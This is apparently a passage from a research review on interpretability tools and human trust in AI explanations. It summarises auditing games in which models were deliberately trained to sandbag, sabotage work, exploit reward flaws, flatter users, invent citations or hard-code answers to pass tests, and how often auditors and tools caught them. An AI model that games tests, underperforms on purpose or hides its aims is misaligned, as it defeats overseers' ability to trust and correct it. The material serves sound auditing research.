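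Across many features, the influence the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching a feature off. But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results differed more with every layer. Short chains in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

### How often the graphs were informative

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, a selection they call biased. They add that even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does, and that their diagrams are simplifications based on subjective choices.

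The one-quarter figure is also the researchers' own estimate of how often they were satisfied, not how often they were right. A satisfying graph can be wrong, though testing by intervention reduces that risk, and a graph that nobody can interpret may still contain accurate information.

A finished diagram can leave out most of what the software found. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) examined a public graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. A person had placed 21 features in five groups, and only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these groups.

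### Automating the labels and groups

Labelling and grouping the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do this for between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph. They tested it on 100 questions like the Dallas one, where the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. GPT-5 mini found a group for this intermediate step in 97 of them. Amplifying these groups made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

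Patel and colleagues knew beforehand which step to look for, so success was easier to recognise than it would be with an unfamiliar behaviour. Earlier work had already shown how models reach the answer in arithmetic, but the automatic labels were too coarse to capture that method.

They also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 other graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It chose correctly 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. On a second test, which used passages of text, both kinds of group scored about 82%. These tests measure how easily a language model can recognise a group. A person may have had good reason to combine features with different descriptions if they play the same part in producing the answer.

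In a more open-ended trial, software annotated 1,000 graphs and a language model narrowed them down to ten, of which the researchers found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B added "Fork" to a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model's longer continuation named a river. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. That is plausible, but highways often follow rivers, so the features might reflect only the topic.

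Birardi and Paulo instead judged groups of features by their effects. To address the finding that untrained models can get good label scores, they compared labelled features with random ones from the same layers. They first observed each feature on several related prompts, which can change what it seems to detect. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on the word "is", so a reader might have taken it for a detector of that word. On the other prompts, it was active on the small word just before "capital", such as "the" or "as". They concluded that it helps the model say "capital".

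The researchers then asked the model the same question about each of the 49 other US states, suppressing that state's features and activating those for Texas, to see whether it would answer "Austin".

| Features activated for Texas | Answer changed to Austin (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Human groups | 38 |
| Most influential features, ignoring labels | 6 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 |

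This is good evidence that the labels identified features that affect the answer, and that neither chance nor feature strength can explain the result. It is weaker evidence that automatic groups match human ones, because the features to suppress came from the automatic method in both cases. The labels were also less dependable for painters' first names, where only 18.9% of similar swaps succeeded.

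### Whether the graphs are stable and specific

An attribution graph can leave out features that matter, but a reader may take it as a full list. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows this problem for TopK SAEs. Many features score just below the cutoff, so they count as inactive and do not appear in the graph. When Li switched off one feature, the set of active features in the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard graph holds this set fixed, so it cannot predict the change.

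Li's corrected graph picks the active features again after each change. In one pair of SAEs, this reduced the typical error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect. Yet on a grammar task, the corrected graph predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the standard one, so a graph that describes the features better is not always a better guide to what the model will do. The size of the problem in Anthropic's graphs is unknown, because Li studied very small models and Anthropic's graphs use a different rule for deciding which features are active.

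Readers may also assume that a graph for a task shows something specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this assumption with circuits, the parts of a model that seem most responsible for a behaviour. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, first using large components and then individual neurons.

The large components varied little between examples of a task but were not specific to it. With one of the two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The individual neurons were specific to their task but varied widely between examples, and a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task.

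The circuits also depended on the method used. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits with an overlap of just 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of these methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped more, at 0.56. A researcher who used only one method would not have seen this disagreement. Most of these circuits consist of parts of the original model rather than SAE-like features, though Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features have similar problems.

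### How accurately people read features

Most of these studies test labels and graphs but not the people who read them, so evidence on human readers is limited. Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring readers' accuracy when they watched three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability use the team's interface. The researchers sorted features into five categories, such as features with a good explanation, features whose explanation missed the context, and features with no coherent pattern. Software then extended the researchers' judgements to features they had not read.

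To score these judgements, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours labelling 233 of the features, with help from a language model. The experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against these, on a measure that weights each category equally and on which 1 is perfect agreement. The author's labels are also a matter of judgement, so an expert who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. The experts agreed only moderately to substantially with one another, and differed mainly in how strict they were about calling an explanation good.

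People caught faults that automatic scores missed. A rule based only on those scores identified 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained. The three experts, with the software extending their judgements, identified between 67% and 87% of these incoherent features. Because this comparison is with an automatic rule, it doesn't show whether the machine-written explanations improved or worsened the experts' judgements.

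One expert usually read the explanations before the examples, and later changed three judgements from "needs revision" to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the first interpretation a person sees influences what they notice afterwards. The two experts who looked at the examples first showed no such pattern. But in one of the three cases, the explanation was the word "missing", and the expert changed the judgement after finding phrases such as "citation omitted" in the examples, which may have been a sensible correction. With three people, the study can only suggest that reading order matters.

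Kerrigan and colleagues observed five PhD students who used SAE features to explore the news classifier for 30 minutes. The students liked the interface but wanted to see whole articles, because short excerpts did not always give enough context to tell what a feature represented. An excerpt could also activate a feature differently when entered on its own, which was partly why some students doubted the quality of the SAE. The researchers collected opinions about the tool but did not score whether the students interpreted the features correctly.

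Neither study measured confidence, so neither can show whether people who read SAE features are overconfident. To test this directly, researchers could ask readers how sure they are of a label and then check how well they predict when the feature will be active in new text.

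## Tests of whether interpretability tools help auditors

Correctly labelled features are useful to an auditor only if they help to reveal what a model does. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests, and ask auditors who don't know about the behaviour to find it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can score the auditors, which they couldn't do in a real audit, where nobody knows the answer in advance. A tool's uplift is the difference in auditors' success rates with and without it.

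### Human auditors

In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden aim of earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were judged. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams discovered this aim. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the team using it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also recorded how sure their auditors were. A team of three or four people examined five models. Two were sandbagging (scoring below their real ability on some tests), and three were harmless. In the first round, the auditors had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use a probe, a simple detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second round, they had another 80 hours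 and could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first round, the auditors were on average 89% sure of their verdicts but got one of the five right, a gap of 69 points. In the second, they were on average 77% sure and got two right, a gap of 37 points. They remained 95% sure that the model Yew was sandbagging, although it was essentially a copy of a small model they had been given as a harmless reference.

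These gaps probably overstate the auditors' real overconfidence. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each harmless one. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors likely exaggerated their estimates for this reason. The game also involved only one team and five models.

The auditors' errors did not come from trusting an interpretability tool too much either. In the first round, they relied mainly on prompts and on the models' written answers. The probe correctly and consistently indicated deception in Cedar, but the auditors weren't sure it was detecting the right thing, and they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. They had some reason to discount the probe, because it also raised false alarms about other models. After the game, the researchers tried SAEs and found some suspicious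 features, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging, and they could not say whether SAEs would have helped the auditors win.

A human auditor did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three of the five models tested sabotaged work at Anthropic and had not been trained to hide it. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Within two hours, the auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations that the agent had rated most worrying. Nobody used an interpretability tool, so the test shows what a person can do with readable evidence of behaviour but does not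 measure how much such tools help.

### An AI investigator and 56 models

Human auditors cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so in 2025 researchers began replacing them with AI agents. One agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

AuditBench, released in February 2026, uses such an agent to compare tools. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them described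 the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model, which gave 896 runs per set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
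| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not use the model's internals. With the best one, a second language model wrote many text fragments, the audited model continued them, and the investigator saw all the continuations. When the investigator had to write the fragments itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any group of models. Results for tools that use a model's internal activity depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Among the easiest models to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among the models least likely to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

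SAEs did help in some cases. In one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the investigator succeeded more often with automated text completion, in 15 of 16 runs.

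Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons why tools that produced relevant evidence often failed to help. One is that the investigator used them too little. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available but not automated, the investigator never tried it.

A tool's output can also distract the investigator from better lines of inquiry. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it used those questions to test ideas taken from them. Under honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The same investigator did much better with chat alone, which is evidence that a tool made an auditor perform worse rather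 than just failing to help.

The last reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. An SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. This was similar to the mistake made by the data scientists who noticed a jump at age 38 but didn't ask what had caused it.

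Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

### Tools that describe internal activity in English

Users of an SAE have to interpret a list of features, whereas two newer tools produce sentences. One of them, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A user might select part of a conversation and ask what the other model was considering at that point.

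A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short description, and the second, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

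$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the model from the 2025 game with human teams. AI agents with an NLA found the source of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with the comparison tools. Unlike agents in earlier work, those with an NLA could find it without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. This is clear evidence that the NLA helped, though the test covered only one deliberately altered model.

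NLA explanations also contain made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, so they look for ideas that recur across neighbouring tokens and check important findings with other methods.

Auditors cannot rely on the training to remove such errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction test does not penalise a false addition if the activation can still be recovered. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more broadly that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a model that seems to believe it is being tested. NLA descriptions mention testing less often when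 researchers make a prompt more realistic, which would happen if the model held that belief, but also if the activation only encoded that the prompt looked artificial.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The behaviours in AuditBench were planted, so a tool that finds them might not explain behaviour that nobody intended. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE searches a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find its cause.

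In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining a script that contained this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The original names had evidently led Gemma to treat 10 as the upper limit.

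Each experiment of this kind provides a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. For the renamed function, the change was 83 points, so the right answer was yes. Some agents had only the conversation and the edit, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Those agents could read Gemma's internal activity but could not alter it or edit the prompt, because then they could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

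The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that an agent gave a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

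No tool helped any of the agents. The result was the same with more tool calls, with better instructions, and on a second, smaller target model. Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE, and the NLA cut its advantage over guessing by almost half.

The agents did use the tools. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The agents had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. An agent that saw only the conversation put the chance at 50%. The NLA descriptions gave no sign that Gemma knew about MiniLM's limitation, so the agent with the NLA lowered its estimate to 25%. Gemma kept recommending the same kind of model, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

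In another case, the NLA misled the agent. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma chose "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for its fame. The agent's estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter fell from 56% to 32%, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

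The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the NLA, Opus became worse at recognising edits that mattered (accuracy fell from 73% to 63%) and better at recognising edits that did not (accuracy rose from 74% to 81%). When the NLA changed Opus's verdict, the new verdict was usually that the edit would have no effect.

The descriptions rarely contained the information Opus needed. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases in which the edit changed the behaviour. The NLA output that Opus saw explicitly stated the cause in three of them (0.6%). It contained a supporting clue in 47%, but also in 30% of the cases where the edit had no effect, and most of these clues added little to what Opus could already read in the conversation. An agent that finds no mention of a cause may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

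Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave concepts in a model's activity that are unrelated to the conversation. If a model is keeping a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that nobody has mentioned. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was one of many visible details, and the auditor had to work out which one mattered.

NLAs can be defended as tools for suggesting explanations rather than choosing between them, but auditors may need more help with choosing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude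 models a description of this behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by one model and in six of ten by the other.

CHIVE is limited to behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain, and an auditor with access to the model could make that change directly. Some effects may be impossible to predict from reading alone, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score. CHIVE's auditors, like those in AuditBench, were AI agents. Human auditors might notice odd descriptions that agents miss, or find fluent but wrong ones more convincing.

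The scores in the table depend only on how an agent ranked the claims. They would be the same if the agent had moved every probability closer to 0% or 100% while keeping the order. A lack of uplift in these scores therefore doesn't show whether the tools made agents overconfident.

### Tools that did help

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found a small but consistent gain from a simpler tool. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule based on one to four of the facts. Some copies explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one based on other facts. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the rest.

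| Information added to the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when asked for its reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the output, like the gradient heat maps used on dog pictures, raised accuracy by about four to six points. SAE features and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. In a separate analysis, relevance patching scores mostly reflected whether a fact was part of the rule, while SAE scores hardly did. The rules were planted, but every fact they used was visible in the prompt, so the result is consistent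 with the idea that current tools are poor at identifying which visible detail matters.

Accuracy was about two points lower with false explanations, a difference that chance could explain. The explanations did influence the agent's reasoning, though. It named facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

The newest evidence of a benefit comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions revealed knowledge that the model had but could not state. The benefit may be smaller for stronger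 models, because Claude Opus 4.8 judged all three much better than Qwen from the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is close to the question in CHIVE. They improved the NLA by giving it activations from more layers and earlier words, and by rewarding true claims. It then made fewer false claims and did better on most tests, but not on this one. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt.

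## Why an explanation can raise confidence without raising accuracy

An AI's answer and its explanation can affect people differently. In the three-stage experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a visual pattern. The explanations were either heat maps or written arguments, and the students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each stage.

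| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but did not raise their confidence. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation, by a small but statistically significant amount, though their accuracy did not improve further. Some of that rise may have come from looking at the puzzle again, since no students answered a third time without an explanation.

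Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation in place of one's own judgement, does not easily explain these results on its own. If it drove confidence, the students should have become more confident when the AI's answer appeared, but they did not. They were also selective about accepting its answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1, and 35.9% if they had rated it at 5.

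### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how things work better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked participants to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question about the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

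SHAP could create a similar illusion. A user who sees that a bad credit record raised one applicant's risk may feel that they know how the model works, even though SHAP credits don't show how features combine. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this with 107 online workers, most of whom had no practical experience of AI. The workers studied a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, first from its predictions alone and then from a table of 16 loan requests, shaded to show the SHAP credits. They rated their understanding five times during the study, on a scale from 1 to 7.

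| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In the test, the workers had to predict the model's output. On average, they got 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned something, but less than they had thought. By the end, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

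This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence for the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described. In the original experiments, people realized how little they understood when they tried to explain a mechanism. The online workers barely changed their ratings until they learned that they had failed most of the test, and that news would lower most people's ratings whatever had inflated them. In a supervised group of 40, ratings did fall after the writing task, from 4.60 to 3.95. Everyone who took the test had already seen the SHAP table, so the study cannot show whether SHAP improved people's predictions. The extra time they spent with the model may also have raised their ratings.

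A fall in self-rated understanding may also reflect a general loss of confidence. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zip works, people also said they knew less about how snow forms. Two of the three experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, so rating the same items twice cannot account for the result. The usual theory, that explaining something reveals specific gaps in what a person knows about it, does not account for the lower ratings on snow.

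Easy access to explanations may strengthen the illusion, because people can mistake access to knowledge for their own knowledge. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports that using ChatGPT magnifies it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. However, those experts were not reading explanations of AI models.

### Explanations without content

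An explanation might reassure people regardless of its content. In an experiment by Langer and others, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted this idea to an app that recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

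| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm (of 10) | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad (of 10) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations seem to have affected both trust and behaviour. But one of them also included the claim that users would get the best result by following the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. That gives no insight into the algorithm, but it is a claim about the salad, and people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. So the experiment does not isolate the effect of merely having an explanation. It also did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was misplaced.

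Other experiments suggest that people do respond to an explanation's content. In the antidepressant study, a placebo explanation made little difference to clinicians who received wrong recommendations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. This would be surprising if any explanation were enough to reassure people.

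Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found that people who saw explanations for an AI's answers reported trusting it more than people who saw only the answers, yet fewer of them followed it. The 80 participants judged whether each of ten songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then saw the AI's answers, half of them wrong, and could change their own. One group also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

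Neither result is strong. Only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), so they had more reason to keep their own answers.

### Faith in numbers

Numbers can make an explanation look precise and objective to readers who don't know what the numbers measure. Ehsan and others found that even people with a background in AI trusted numbers in this way. Spillner and colleagues describe earlier research in which stating an AI's accuracy increased trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%.

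But seeing numbers does not always make people more likely to agree with a model. In the experiment with the discriminatory bar-exam model, people who saw accuracy figures agreed with the model no more often than those who did not. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a second test, in which 80 students answered ten law-school reasoning questions. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each and was right on six. One group of 20 saw only its answers, and another also saw the probability it gave each option.

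People who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities corrected 35.0% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers, even though it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Those who saw the probabilities also accepted right answers less often (55.0% against 62.5%). The study had few participants, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that numbers make people accept advice.

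### Confirmation bias and after-the-fact stories

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to give it too much weight. Someone who expects married people to earn more may accept a plot that shows this without checking further. Data scientists gave plausible explanations of the census plots even when the researchers had rearranged the feature names. But they gave them after seeing the plots, so it is impossible to tell whether an earlier belief shaped what they saw or whether they made up a justification afterwards.

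The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues allows a rough comparison between errors caused by prior beliefs and errors caused by the look of a plot. Machine-learning practitioners answered multiple-choice questions about the census model. Each question had two tempting wrong answers, one that followed from a common belief about income and one that seemed obvious from a quick look at the plot. One question asked what the model had predicted for a particular person. Practitioners could wrongly choose a low income because the person had never married, or because one large negative bar stood out in the plot.

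When practitioners with explanation tools chose wrong answers, they mainly chose the visually obvious ones, and less often those based on common beliefs. This is some evidence against confirmation bias as the main cause of their mistakes, but it is not decisive because the researchers had to guess which beliefs participants held. Some participants did say that the plots matched common sense, or that they used a tool only to confirm what they already thought.

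A direct test of confirmation bias would record what people believe, then randomly show them explanations that agree or disagree with those beliefs. In the experiment on student drop-outs, which came fairly close to this, people decided faster when the AI agreed with their first answer. This fits confirmation bias, but spending less time on a case when a second opinion agrees can also be sensible.

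### Limited attention

Kaur and colleagues designed their experiment to test a different idea, that people stop looking once an answer seems good enough (economists call this satisficing). They divided 119 machine learning practitioners, who averaged over three years of experience, into five groups. Two groups saw ready-made plots, from a GAM or from SHAP. Two used interactive tools from Microsoft and Google that let them filter the data and try out changes. The last group had an ordinary programming notebook with no explanation tool built in.

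| | No built-in tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Microsoft's tool | Google's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Time on the questions (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Reported mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.47 | 4.72 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40%, and practitioners with explanation tools did hardly better than that. Those without the tools were more accurate and less confident. Across all participants, lower confidence went with higher accuracy (r = −0.25), though this accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that explanation tools make technical experts both more confident and less accurate.

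The group without a built-in tool could still get explanations by writing code to make their own plots or by opening optional hints, which contained some of the same material. So the experiment is better evidence that receiving finished plots is worse than having to produce or look for them. Hints alone probably do not explain the difference, since people with the interactive tools opened at least as many hints and still scored about 41%.

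The pattern of mistakes fits inattention better than persuasion by a plausible explanation. Based on the reported counts, tempting but wrong answers rose from 35% of all answers without built-in tools to 43% with them, while wrong answers that the researchers had not designed to be tempting rose from 6% to 15%. Neither a striking plot nor a common belief readily explains this second group, which made up more than half of the extra mistakes.

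People who had spent more time with explanation tools were less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answer, but experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how often people made this mistake. Experience did not predict whether people settled for a quick answer in general.

### Interfaces that force people to think

If people accept wrong advice because they barely think about it, making them think should help. Designers can do this with cognitive forcing, such as making users wait before they see an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment on this by Buçinca and others. Participants had to change the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI.

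Forcing people to think made them follow the AI's advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. More careful thought should help people tell right advice from wrong, so part of the effect may have been a general reluctance to follow the AI. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives companies a commercial reason not to use those designs.

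The benefit may also depend on the user. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that people in the 2021 experiment who enjoyed effortful thinking generally performed better than those who did not. Cau and Spano found no such difference in their own experiment, in which 288 people judged loan applications without any forcing.

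Their results are also a reason not to judge explanations by how easy they are to understand. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Participants found them harder to understand than other kinds, but they improved accuracy, mainly by helping people accept the AI's correct predictions.

More time does not guarantee better judgement either, as the loan experiment with the slow but easily misled users of the GPT-4 chatbot showed.

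### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who follow wrong advice are often making a choice. Checking an answer takes effort, and people do it when they expect it to be worthwhile. The idea can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that the AI is wrong with probability $p$, that a correct answer earns a reward $B$, and that checking always catches a mistake. Checking pays if

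$$pB > \min(c_{\text{alone}},\, c_{\text{explanation}})$$

where $c_{\text{alone}}$ is the effort of solving the problem unaided and $c_{\text{explanation}}$ is the effort of checking the AI's answer with the explanation. Without an explanation, only $c_{\text{alone}}$ counts. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time and a correct answer earns 100 points, checking is worth 30 points. The table uses invented costs.

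| Task | Effort alone | Effort with explanation | Worth checking without explanation? | Worth checking with explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Hard, clear explanation | 60 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Hard, difficult explanation | 60 | 50 | No | No |

An explanation changes behaviour only in the middle row, where it makes a hard problem easy to check. If the reward doubled, checking would be worth 60 points, and reading the difficult explanation would also be worthwhile.

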